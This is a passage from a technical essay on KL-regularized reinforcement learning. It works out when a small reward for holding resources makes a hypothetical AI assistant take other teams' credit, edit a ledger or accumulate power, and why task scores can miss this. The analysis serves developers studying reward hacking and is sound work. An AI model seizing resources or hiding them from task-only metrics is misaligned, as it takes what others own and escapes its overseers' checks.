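The same exponential sensitivity can reduce the variety of a model's answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of distinct good answers in the optimum depends mainly on the penalty strength and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability. With β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 points more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000. According to the project page, such a weak penalty leaves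 effectively a single solution. But if two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay the same at every β. If two ways of taking other teams' credit were equally lucrative and one was a hundred times more common under the reference policy, it would therefore still be a hundred times more common after the takeover.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how sharp the change is. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training on noisy rewards with a penalty on KL(π0‖π), the reverse of the usual order. In this analysis, the share of bad answers settles between zero and one with the penalty, instead of going to either extreme depending on how reliable the reward is. The theorem on correct and incorrect answers also covers this penalty, and for the one-in-a-billion behaviour it gives a more gradual rise that starts much earlier. The probability of a seizure reaches 50% when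 the bonus is about 2β, at a weight of 0.2 in a million, then 75% at twice that weight and 95% at ten times it. Rarity offers almost no protection because this penalty averages over the reference policy's outputs.

### Payoffs of every size

Resource payoffs usually come in more than two sizes. Suppose instead that the payoff has the Pareto distribution used earlier, with a median of one unit and a probability of 1/(2x²) of exceeding x, but is capped at M = one million units. The reference policy then reaches the cap with probability 1/(2M²), or once in two trillion runs. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for always reaching the cap is 2.83 points, so the threshold weight is about 2.8 in a million.

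The two-outcome formula still works because hardly any runs under the optimal policy have intermediate payoffs. At the threshold weight, the tilted Pareto density falls until the payoff reaches about 106,000 units, then rises to the cap. Roughly half of the runs under the optimal policy collect a few units, as ordinary runs do under the reference policy. Nearly all the others reach the cap or come within a few percent of it, and fewer than one run in a million collects between 1,000 and 500,000 units. So it makes practically no difference where in that range the developer draws the line between ordinary runs and seizures.

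For a cap M, the threshold weight is approximately

β ln(2M²)/M = β (2 ln M + 0.69)/M

and it therefore falls roughly as ln(M)/M. The table compares it with the threshold for an exponential payoff that has the same median.

| Cap M, in units | Reference probability of reaching the cap, Pareto payoff | Threshold weight, Pareto payoff | Threshold weight, exponential payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | about 0.07 |
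| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.07 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 0.07 |

Under the Pareto distribution, multiplying the cap by ten makes the bonus ten times larger but adds only 4.6 nats of rarity. For the exponential payoff, the threshold stays near the earlier limit of 0.69β however high the cap is.

With a thinner power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x², the threshold weight would only about double. A lognormal payoff with a median of one unit and a log-scale standard deviation of 1, capped at a million, has a threshold of about 9.9 in a million, 3.5 times the Pareto threshold. As the cap rises, the thresholds for all of these heavy-tailed payoffs fall towards zero, consistent with the earlier result that no positive weight is small enough to stop an unbounded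 payoff from taking over.

### Collapse boundaries in trained models

Solving the threshold condition for β gives the weakest penalty that keeps seizures at or below one half:

β = (εM − c) / ln((1 − p)/p)

Multiplying every reward by ten should also multiply this critical β by ten. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (Wang, 2026) tested a similar prediction on diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. The shapes of the molecule alanine dipeptide fall into three clusters. Wang rewarded a model for generating shapes near one cluster and looked for the collapse boundary, the smallest β at which the model still covered enough of the clusters. Over a thousandfold range of reward scales, the boundary rose almost in proportion to the scale, with a slope of 0.96 on logarithmic axes, compared with a predicted slope of 1.

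The absolute level of the boundary was much harder to predict. The same molecule gave a boundary of 0.224 when the model worked in one compressed representation of the data and 0.00316 in another, a 71-fold difference, although the exact optima for the two representations had similar boundaries. In the representation with the lower boundary, the trained model collapsed at a β more than 80 times as large as predicted from its exact optimum. Across 72 simpler configurations with well-separated clusters, the measured boundary averaged 2.4 times the predicted one, but in separate tests it was between 0.22 and 0.65 times the prediction. Wang traces most of the discrepancy to the learned policy, which either cannot represent the optimum well or has not finished moving towards it.

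Losing coverage of a few ordinary clusters is a different problem from seizing resources once in a billion runs, and Wang's reward has no rare, very large payoff. Still, the measurements suggest that the formula predicts changes in a threshold better than its exact value. A developer whose weight is 20% below the calculated threshold should not rely on that margin.

### Why task scores can miss the takeover

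If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the tilt acts on them separately, as in the earlier case of independent light-tailed payoffs. The resource term then leaves the whole distribution of V unchanged, including its average, its spread and the frequency of failures. If the assistant starts out succeeding at half its jobs and β is 0.05, the optimal policy fails about one job in 485 million, whether or not the developer rewards leftover credit. With the bonus at its full weight, the policy also takes other teams' credit in practically every run, and a test that scores only the quality of the work cannot detect this.

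Other measurements can reveal the problem. Because the two behaviors are independent, their contributions to the KL divergence add up. Learning to do every job adds 0.69 nats, and learning to seize credit every time adds another 9.21. A developer who expected less than one nat would have reason to investigate a divergence of 9.9. The total reward also rises to about 11 points, and the job can account for only one of them. Recording the average of X separately from V would show the problem directly.

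The takeover can go unnoticed even if task success and seizing credit are not strictly independent. If only one in 20 seizing runs succeeds under the reference policy, compared with half of ordinary runs, the tilt concentrates probability on the seizing runs that succeed. The optimal policy then seizes credit almost every time and fails only about one job in 25 million. Task scores drop noticeably only if success and seizure almost never occur in the same run.

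Suppose that a seizure always ruins the job, and that the developer gradually lowers β from a very high value with ε = 0.001. Without the bonus, the success rate would climb steadily from 50% towards 100%. With the bonus, it peaks at about 63% at β = 1.6, when the assistant seizes credit in 3.5% of runs. It then drops to 37% at β = 1.02, where the assistant seizes credit in about half of runs, and to 6% at β = 0.8. In this case the developer gets an early warning, because the success rate starts to fall long before the bonus dominates.

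*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this rise and fall in methods that sample several answers and select one by its score. The paper treats the true reward as a function of the imperfect score. Under conditions that hold for picking the best of n answers, it proves that as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. If the reward rises and then falls, the turning point is called the hacking threshold, and the paper proposes an algorithm that finds it and stops there. The algorithm needs measurements of the true reward. If those measurements cover only the quality of the work, and seizures do not affect that quality, there is no turning point to find.

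### Spending a fixed KL budget

A fixed budget changes both how often the policy seizes resources and what happens to the task. The divergence of any policy has one part for the shift between ordinary and seizing runs and another for changes within each group. The cheapest way to raise the probability of seizing from p to q leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, and it costs

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

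When p is tiny, the denominator 1 − p can be ignored. For the one-in-a-billion behaviour, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats if the policy seizes resources in 1% of runs, 9.7 nats if it does so in half of runs, and 20.7 nats if it does so in every run. For small q, Kwa and colleagues use the simpler approximation q ln(q/p), which gives 0.16 nats for the 1% case.

For the small term to dominate, the KL budget must be at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)) nats, the KL divergence at q = 1/2. A smaller budget prevents this no matter how large M or ε is, which no fixed β can guarantee. With a budget of one nat, the policy can seize resources in at most 5.9% of runs, which may still be far too often if each seizure is a disaster.

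With a larger budget, the policy can gain from both the task and the resource payoff, and the two then compete. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the best policy under a budget is again an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget. Mroueh also proves that if the reward's tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and 10 nats, the limit is 4.47 points, and a Gaussian main reward reaches it exactly.

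Suppose that seizing resources is a one-in-a-billion event, independent of V, that earns a bonus of 100 points. If a policy uses all 10 nats on the task, the last nat raises the average of V by about 0.22 points. Each nat used on seizures makes them roughly 5 percentage points more likely, which adds about 5 points to the average bonus. The best policy therefore moves nearly the whole budget to seizures. It seizes resources in 51.5% of runs and raises the average of V by only 0.21 points instead of 4.47.

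| Bonus for a seizure, εM | Probability of seizing with a 10-nat budget | Gain in average V with a 10-nat budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 42% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 51.5% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 0.02 |

Without a resource payoff, a fixed penalty of β = 0.224 produces the same policy as the 10-nat budget, with a gain in V of 4.47 points. Adding the 100-point bonus under that penalty leaves the gain unchanged, but the policy seizes resources in practically every run and its divergence rises to 30.7 nats. With the same bonus, the 10-nat budget limits seizures to about half of all runs but eliminates nearly all of the gain in V.

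Developers who adjust β automatically to hit a target divergence are in the same position as those with a budget. In this example, the controller would have to raise β from 0.224 to 4.8 to keep the divergence at 10 nats. Task scores would then fall sharply, which would at least make the takeover visible, whereas with a fixed penalty the scores would stay as high as before.

Kwa and colleagues give a toy argument that, when the divergence is capped, the policy gives up quality before it gives up exploiting the error in the reward. These figures support the argument when the bonus is large, since the frequency of seizures levels off just below 52% while the gain in V shrinks towards zero. But the gain shrinks only in inverse proportion to the bonus, and when a seizure is worth 10 points, the policy still keeps nearly half of the improvement it could have made on the task. Their expectation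 that V ends up near its reference level therefore requires a payoff that is very large relative to the spread of V, which is possible when the severity of each exploit has no cap.

Neither form of the objective distinguishes good changes from bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves from the reference but penalizes deviations in all directions equally. In its experiments with a small language model, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration.

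A budget can also be looser than it sounds, because in Mroueh's formulation it limits the divergence averaged over prompts. Suppose that only 1% of prompts give the model any opportunity to seize resources, and that the reference model does so once in a billion attempts on those prompts. A policy that seizes resources every time diverges from the reference model by 20.7 nats on each of those prompts, but by only 0.21 nats averaged over all prompts. A budget of one nat would hold seizures below 6% if every prompt offered the opportunity, but here it allows the model to take every opportunity it gets. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because the threshold weight applies to each prompt separately.

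## Deciding whether resource payoffs are heavy-tailed

To apply the threshold formula to a real system, a developer needs to know how much of a payoff's rarity the policy can change and how the payoff's tail behaves. A large payoff can be rare because the reference policy seldom tries for it or because attempts seldom succeed. Training can make attempts common, but it can't change the randomness in the environment.

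### Rare attempts and rare successes

In the one-in-a-billion example, with M = 1,000,000 units and β = 0.1, every attempt succeeded and the threshold weight was 2.07 in a million. Suppose now that the reference policy attempts a seizure just as often, but only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, at random. An attempt then collects 1,000 units on average, and this average replaces M in the formula:

threshold weight = β ln((1 − p)/p) / (sM)

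Here p is the base probability of an attempt and s is the chance that it succeeds. The threshold weight rises a thousandfold, to 0.00207. At that weight, the optimal policy attempts to seize resources in half of its runs and succeeds in one run in 2,000.

Counting successes in the reference policy's runs does not show whether they are rare because of the model's choices or because of luck. Suppose a seizure requires a three-digit code and the reference policy guesses at random. If the code is the same in every run, one particular guess always works, and training can make that guess more common. Guessing correctly adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of rarity, so the threshold weight is 2.76 in a million. If the system draws a new code for each run, no guess is better than any other, and the threshold weight is 750 times as high, at 2.07 in a thousand. In both cases, the reference policy succeeds once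 in a trillion runs. A developer can distinguish them by replaying the actions of a successful run several times with fresh randomness. The payoff will recur if it came from the model's choices, but usually not if it came from luck.

If the new code stays valid for the whole run and the assistant can try all 1,000 possibilities, guessing always succeeds eventually. If the reference policy also keeps guessing once it starts, the threshold weight returns to 2.07 in a million. If the system instead locks the account after three different guesses, the probability of success, s, is 0.003 and the threshold weight is 690 in a million.

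### The error of tilting over luck

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains what goes wrong when the exponential tilt covers the environment's luck as well as the policy's actions. Levine's tutorial rewards a policy for randomness in its actions, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. It multiplies each run's probability by the exponential of the run's total reward and then works backwards from the last step to find the value of every action. Write W for the value of a state. When an action leads to a random next state, this method gives the action the value

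reward + β ln E[exp(W(next state)/β)]

where the average is over the environment's luck. One excellent outcome can dominate that average even if it is unlikely and the likely outcomes are terrible. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking. In effect, the calculation lets the policy change the environment's probabilities and charges it a KL penalty for doing so, although no real agent has that option.

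The correction is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimize only the actions. The value of an action is then

reward + E[W(next state)]

and the policy still tilts its own choices, in proportion to the reference probability times the exponential of this value divided by β.

The difference is large when success is rare. Suppose a successful seizure earns 2.07 points, β is 0.1 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Tilting over luck gives an attempt a value of 1.38 points, but an attempt earns only 0.002 points on average.

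The heavy-tailed grants of credit described earlier, which arrive whatever the assistant does, therefore affect the calculation only through their average. The exception is a random payoff whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, such as one that follows a power law with an exponent of 1 or less. An action that leads to such a payoff has infinite value even when the calculation treats luck correctly.

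### How choices can produce a heavy tail

A series of ordinary decisions can produce a heavy tail if their gains compound. Suppose the assistant starts with one unit and at each step of a run can either stop or use its holdings to acquire more, and the reference policy continues half the time. If each continuation adds one unit, the chance of gaining at least k units is (1/2)^k, an exponential tail. If each continuation doubles the holdings, k continuations lead to 2^k units, so the chance of reaching x units is about 1/x, a power law.

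More generally, if the reference policy continues with probability q and each step multiplies the holdings by G, the exponent of the power law is ln(1/q)/ln G. A reference policy that continues one time in ten has an exponent of 3.3 if holdings double at each step and 1 if they grow tenfold. Before collecting any data, a developer can learn something about the tail by checking whether gains within a run add up or compound. For example, gains compound when a policy buys computing time to earn money for more computing time. If it collects leftover credit from one small account after another, the gains only add up, though the tail can still be heavy if some accounts are far larger than others.

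### What human wealth shows

The best-known power laws for resources describe human wealth. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) estimates the tail exponent of the Kapital 400, a list of Norway's largest fortunes. The exponent averaged about 1.30 between 2011 and 2025 and showed no trend, and the ten largest fortunes made up 29–37% of the total. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) uses exponents of 1.4 for wealth and 3.4 for consumption. With these exponents, a fortune ten times as large is about 25 times as rare in the tail, while consumption ten times as high is about 2,500 times as rare. A reward for the resources an agent holds could likewise have a heavier tail than a reward for the resources it uses.

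If the policy can select actions whose payoffs lie in the tail, the exact exponent matters fairly little. For the earlier Pareto payoff with a cap of one million and β = 0.1, raising the exponent from 1.3 to 3.4 raises the threshold weight only from about 1.9 to 4.8 in a million. This helps because exponents are hard to estimate. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) warns that it can be nearly impossible in practice to tell a strict Pareto distribution from one that is only Pareto-like, and the best estimator depends on which one the data follow.

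Missing the power law altogether is a more serious error, and it is easy to make when most of the data come from ordinary cases. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) reports that British wealth follows an exponential distribution up to about £100,000 and a power law above that. A developer who examined only an AI agent's ordinary runs could likewise find a good exponential fit and wrongly conclude that the payoff was light-tailed. *Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model* (2026) combines national wealth surveys with Forbes's list of billionaires and groups the data into logarithmic bins, so that the many survey households do not dominate the fit. A developer could similarly supplement ordinary runs with a deliberate search for the most lucrative ones.

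Even a well-measured human distribution is weak evidence about a model's plans. It reflects differences among people who have accumulated wealth over decades, whereas the tail of X reflects differences among runs of one policy with one set of permissions. The human distribution also reflects luck as well as choice. In the economic model in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, investment risk that differs between households produces a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2.9 even when nobody values wealth for its own sake. Adding a desire for wealth itself makes the tail heavier, with an exponent of 1.4, though the model was built to match that figure.

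Financial returns are heavy-tailed too, as Kwa and colleagues note, but a trading agent that cannot predict the market cannot select the days with extreme returns. It can choose how much to invest and borrow, so the relevant tail is in how average profit varies across those choices.

The distribution of people's holdings matters more directly when an agent can take them. Suppose an agent can empty one of 10,000 accounts, and that balances start at $1,000 and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.4. If it picks at random, it collects about $3,500 on average. If it can see the balances, it can pick the largest, typically about $900,000. Always choosing that account gives a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from a reference policy that picks at random. Permission to read balances is therefore worth far more to the agent than the average balance.

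### Raw, logarithmic and bounded payoffs

The tail also depends on what X measures. So far X has been the raw amount R that the agent holds. If the reward instead depends on the logarithm, X = ln R, each doubling of R adds the same bonus. If R has a Pareto distribution with exponent a, starting at one unit, then ln R has an exponential distribution with rate a. By the earlier result for exponential payoffs, the optimum exists at any weight below aβ. With a = 1.4 and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.07 points. With a logarithmic payoff, the choice of units also doesn't affect the optimum, because changing from dollars to cents adds the same constant to every run's reward.

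An optimal policy can exist and still hold enormous resources on average. The tilt lowers the exponent of R from a to a − ε/β, and the average of R becomes infinite once the new exponent falls to 1. In the same example, this happens at a weight of 0.02. At weights between 0.02 and 0.07, the average bonus is finite, but only a cap imposed by the environment limits the average amount the agent holds.

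For the credit-collecting assistant, taking the logarithm makes the threshold much higher. An ordinary run ends with $1 and a seizure with $10,000, so X differs by 9.21. A seizure's rarity is also 9.21 nats, so the threshold weight equals β, which is 0.05, compared with 0.000046 per raw dollar. At that weight a seizure earns 0.46 points, nearly half as much as a perfect job. A developer choosing the weight would be unlikely to overlook an incentive that large.

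Several formal definitions of power are logarithmic as well as bounded. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two of them. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about future states. Over T steps it cannot exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions, so ten steps with 1,000 actions each allow at most about 100 bits. Capability-based power is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over a set of goals, where each term is the probability that someone would reach the goal if they pursued it, raised to a fixed exponent of at least 1. With 1,000 goals it cannot exceed about 10 bits.

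Because both measures have upper limits, Z is finite at every weight. But a bounded measure may reward something other than resources. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the interface with the highest empowerment can give broad influence over details irrelevant to every goal. An assistant rewarded for empowerment might generate thousands of distinguishable but useless files and never use another team's credit.

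The theorems by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies use a measure that they call POWER. To calculate it for a state s, they draw reward functions at random from a chosen distribution, find the best total reward the agent could get from s under each, and average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[best total reward from s − reward at s]

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion with each step of delay. We subtract the reward at s because the agent can no longer influence it, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

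The definition requires the random rewards to be bounded, and POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward across all states. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, because it must accept that state's reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, its POWER is 2/3, and with n such states it is n/(n + 1). Increasing the number of states from a million to a billion therefore adds less than one millionth to its POWER.

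A term that rewards POWER once per run therefore cannot dominate with a small weight. If an ordinary run has a POWER of 1/2, a seizure can add at most another 1/2. The table shows the threshold for the one-in-a-billion behaviour under each kind of payoff, assuming that β = 0.1, an ordinary run holds one unit, and the behaviour loses no task reward.

| Largest holding, in units | Threshold weight, raw holdings | Threshold weight, logarithm of holdings | Threshold weight, POWER |
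|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.22 | at least 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | at least 4.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 | at least 4.1 |

Pursuing POWER can still be harmful even though the measure is bounded. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner agreed that maximizing power in the real world would mean accumulating a lot of generally useful resources. The bound limits how much reward each further acquisition can add, but this protection weakens if the agent is rewarded for POWER repeatedly. An agent rewarded at each of 1,000 steps could gain up to 500 points over the run per unit of weight, which would lower the threshold in the table from 4.1 to about 0.004.

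### What determines the largest payoff

For raw holdings, the threshold weight is inversely proportional to M, so the developer needs a reasonable upper estimate of M. The reward depends on the number that the scoring program reads, so if the agent can edit the ledger, M is the largest number the ledger can store, whatever the accounts contain. For a signed 32-bit integer, a common format, that is about 2.1 billion. Otherwise, M is at most the total that the agent's permissions allow it to reach, such as the $10,000 in other teams' accounts.

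Episode length matters most when gains compound. In the doubling example, a run of ten steps can reach 1,024 units and a run of 20 steps about one million. With β = 0.1, the longer run lowers the threshold weight by a factor of about 500, from about 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, even though the longest sequence of continuations becomes a thousand times rarer. When each step adds only one unit, a longer run leaves the weight at which long sequences become attractive near 0.69β, the limit given earlier for an exponential payoff.

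Discounting shortens the effective horizon. Turner and colleagues note that an agent's discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the payoff is at most one unit per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is therefore at most 100 units, however long the run lasts. Levine points out that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the run ends at each step, which is 1% here.

Discounting does not limit the discounted value of holdings that grow faster than the discount shrinks them. If holdings grow by 2% per step and γ is 0.99, each extra step multiplies their discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098. The discounted value then keeps rising, and only the end of the run or a physical limit sets M. With γ = 0.97, the factor is 0.989, so the discounted value is highest at the start.

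Training on short runs can therefore protect against slow accumulation, but not against seizing resources in a single step, as when the assistant transfers credit. It also fails if the score at the end of a run includes an estimate of future value. An assistant that finishes with administrator rights may hold no extra credit yet, but a scoring model that predicts later earnings could still reward it for having those rights.

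Capability limits what a policy can reach in practice. A language model gives almost every sequence of actions some positive probability, so a plan beyond its abilities is usually extremely rare under π0 rather than impossible. The calculation therefore depends on the reference model. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how much information agents' actions carried about later states. The researchers varied the number of boxes in a small grid from four to seven, and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five. As the tasks became more complex, the agents' empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and their average reward fell too.

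These results suggest that the environment's limit can be well above what a given model usually reaches. They also suggest that a developer should repeat the calculation for each new model, since Song and colleagues found that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance. But their measure averages a logarithmic quantity over the states an agent visits. A one-in-a-billion seizure of resources would hardly change that average, so the measure can't be used to estimate M.

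### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, produce heavy-tailed scores. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues considered this result ambiguous.

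They then used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer left tail and no sign of a heavy right tail. Since Llama is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, they concluded that Starling's rewards were probably light-tailed for their purposes.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest values by the (k+1)th highest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. For a power law with exponent a, the result settles near 1/a over a range of k. For Starling's scores on random tokens, it was about 0.20 at small k, which would correspond to an exponent of 5, but it fluctuated at larger k. For the Llama texts, it did not settle over any range of k.

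The Hill estimator uses the logarithms of ratios between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes the estimate even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, the logarithm of the ratio between scores of 3 and 2 is 0.41, but adding 10 to both scores reduces it to 0.08. A Hill estimate is easier to interpret for a quantity with a natural zero, such as an account balance.

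Random sampling also misses very rare outputs, since 16,000 samples seldom include anything rarer than about 9.7 nats. Kwa and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. But its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

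0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026 points. Selecting the best of Llama's ordinary outputs would gain far more at the same divergence. Always using the sequence would gain 2.57 points at a divergence of about 1,340 nats, which is worthwhile only if β is below 0.0019.

This is good evidence that one particular exploit was too improbable to matter. It is weaker evidence about the whole tail, because many sequences might score just as high and their probabilities would add up. The paper acknowledges that a stronger search might find heavier tails. It also leaves open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in their experiments on over-optimization, had heavy-tailed errors.

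Later measurements show that the tail varies with the prompt and with how the outputs were produced. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) calculated Hill estimates for 500 prompts from a chat benchmark, using 1,024 responses to each, and found everything from light to heavy tails. However, their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot make Z infinite, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. In their model, the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ), where κ measures heaviness. Coming within 0.1 of the maximum takes 2.3 nats when κ is 1 and 23 nats when it is 0.1. For resource payoffs, a pooled estimate can therefore hide the prompts on which a large payoff takes few nats to reach. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

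Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In most of their experiments they made the training rewards heavy-tailed artificially, but in one they looked for extreme scores in an unmodified reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The attack passes the response's token IDs directly to the reward model and leaves out the prompt, so nonsensical text can receive a very high score. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the scores developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution.

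The attack shows that a reward model can look safe on ordinary text and still give extreme scores elsewhere, but it does not establish a heavy tail in the sense needed here. Zhang and colleagues compared the average of exp(tU) with its value for a standard normal distribution. A light-tailed distribution such as the exponential would also exceed that value. They also measured scores during the attack, but whether the optimum exists depends on the tail under the reference policy.

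None of these three studies measures the resources an agent collects. Their rewards come from chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and learned models of text quality produce most of the scores. A program that reads an account balance can correctly return a value thousands of times the usual one.

Measuring the total reward could also miss a resource payoff with a small weight. Suppose that V lies between 0 and 1, ε is 0.001, and X is Pareto-distributed with a median of $1 and an exponent of 2. The bonus εX exceeds the whole range of V only when X is above $1,000, which happens in one run in two million. A sample of 16,000 runs, as large as the Llama sample, has less than a 1% chance of containing such a run, so the total reward would look bounded. This is another reason to record X separately. In the same sample, about 80 runs would collect more than $10, compared with about 16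 if the payoff were exponential with the same median, and the largest payoff would typically be around $100 instead of $14.

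## Estimating how often the reference model would seize resources

The threshold weight depends on the base probability p only through its logarithm, so making seizures a million times rarer raises the threshold by just 13.8β/M. In the one-in-a-billion example, with β = 0.1 and M = 1,000,000 units, lowering p to one in 10¹⁵ raises the threshold from 2.07 to 3.45 in a million.

A rough estimate of p is good enough for calculating the threshold, because a tenfold error in p moves the threshold by only 11%. But p matters more when the weight is well below the threshold, because the probability of a seizure is then roughly proportional to p. At a weight of 1.04 in a million, the optimal policy seizes resources in about one run in 32,000 if p is one in a billion, and in one run in 32 billion if p is 10⁻¹⁵.

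KL regularization completely prevents the policy from seizing resources only if the reference model's probability of doing so is exactly zero, which the exponential tilt leaves at zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. A total variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy seize resources in 5% of runs even if the reference model never did.

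A language model's base probability for a behaviour is almost never zero, because the function that produces its token probabilities gives every token a positive value unless the developer blocks it. Even a behaviour as rare as the best sequence in Kwa and colleagues' search, at about 1,340 nats, would have a threshold weight of 134 in a million with the same β and M. That is only 65 times the threshold for the one-in-a-billion behaviour.

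### Imitating people who never seize resources

The reference policy usually learns by imitating people. Even if those people never seize anything, p will not be zero, and the training objective does little to reduce it. Imitation training minimizes the divergence KL(demonstrators‖model), which is only 0.0001 nats if the model seizes credit in one run out of 10,000 and otherwise matches the demonstrators. Lowering p to one in a billion would raise ln(1/p) by 11.5 nats but reduce this divergence by only 0.0001 nats.

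Reinforcement learning then limits a different divergence, that of the new policy from the model. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey it. Suppose that the demonstrators never perform some act, while the model and the new policy both perform it with the same tiny probability. The new policy's divergence from the model is zero, and the demonstrators' divergence from the model is almost zero, but the new policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

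The estimated rarity of a seizure grows only slowly with more demonstrations. If a Bayesian predictor initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after n demonstrations without a seizure, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a seizure in the next run. That is 9.2 nats of rarity after 10,000 demonstrations and 13.8 nats after a million. Even these figures assume that the next run resembles the earlier ones.

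The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers situations unlike the earlier ones. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It averages the predictions of all computer programs that could be generating the data. A program L bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights. In the theorem's setting, trusted people choose the first actions, and later some event happens for the first time.

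The theorem takes any reward function with values between 0 and 1, and any target below the highest expected reward achievable from that point on. It states that some policy beats the target while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. In nats, the proof gives the bound

KL(policy‖imitator) ≤ 0.69Δ

where Δ is a number of bits. It adds up the lengths of the shortest programs that recognize the event, calculate the reward and specify the target, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The published statement divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound.)

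The proof modifies every program in the average. Each modified program makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens, and then predicts the actions of the high-reward policy. The change adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. When the event happens, the modified programs therefore have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The log of the high-reward policy's probability divided by the imitator's is then at most Δ ln 2, which is the bound.

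A Δ of 30 bits would correspond to a base probability of about one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues call the constant in Δ small but give no figure for it, and a program that plans well could be much longer than 30 bits. With a Δ of 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, and the threshold weight in the example could be as high as 69 in a million.

The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations. More data only makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened before, and this difficulty grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also wait for such an event, because copying the imitator in the meantime adds nothing to its KL divergence.

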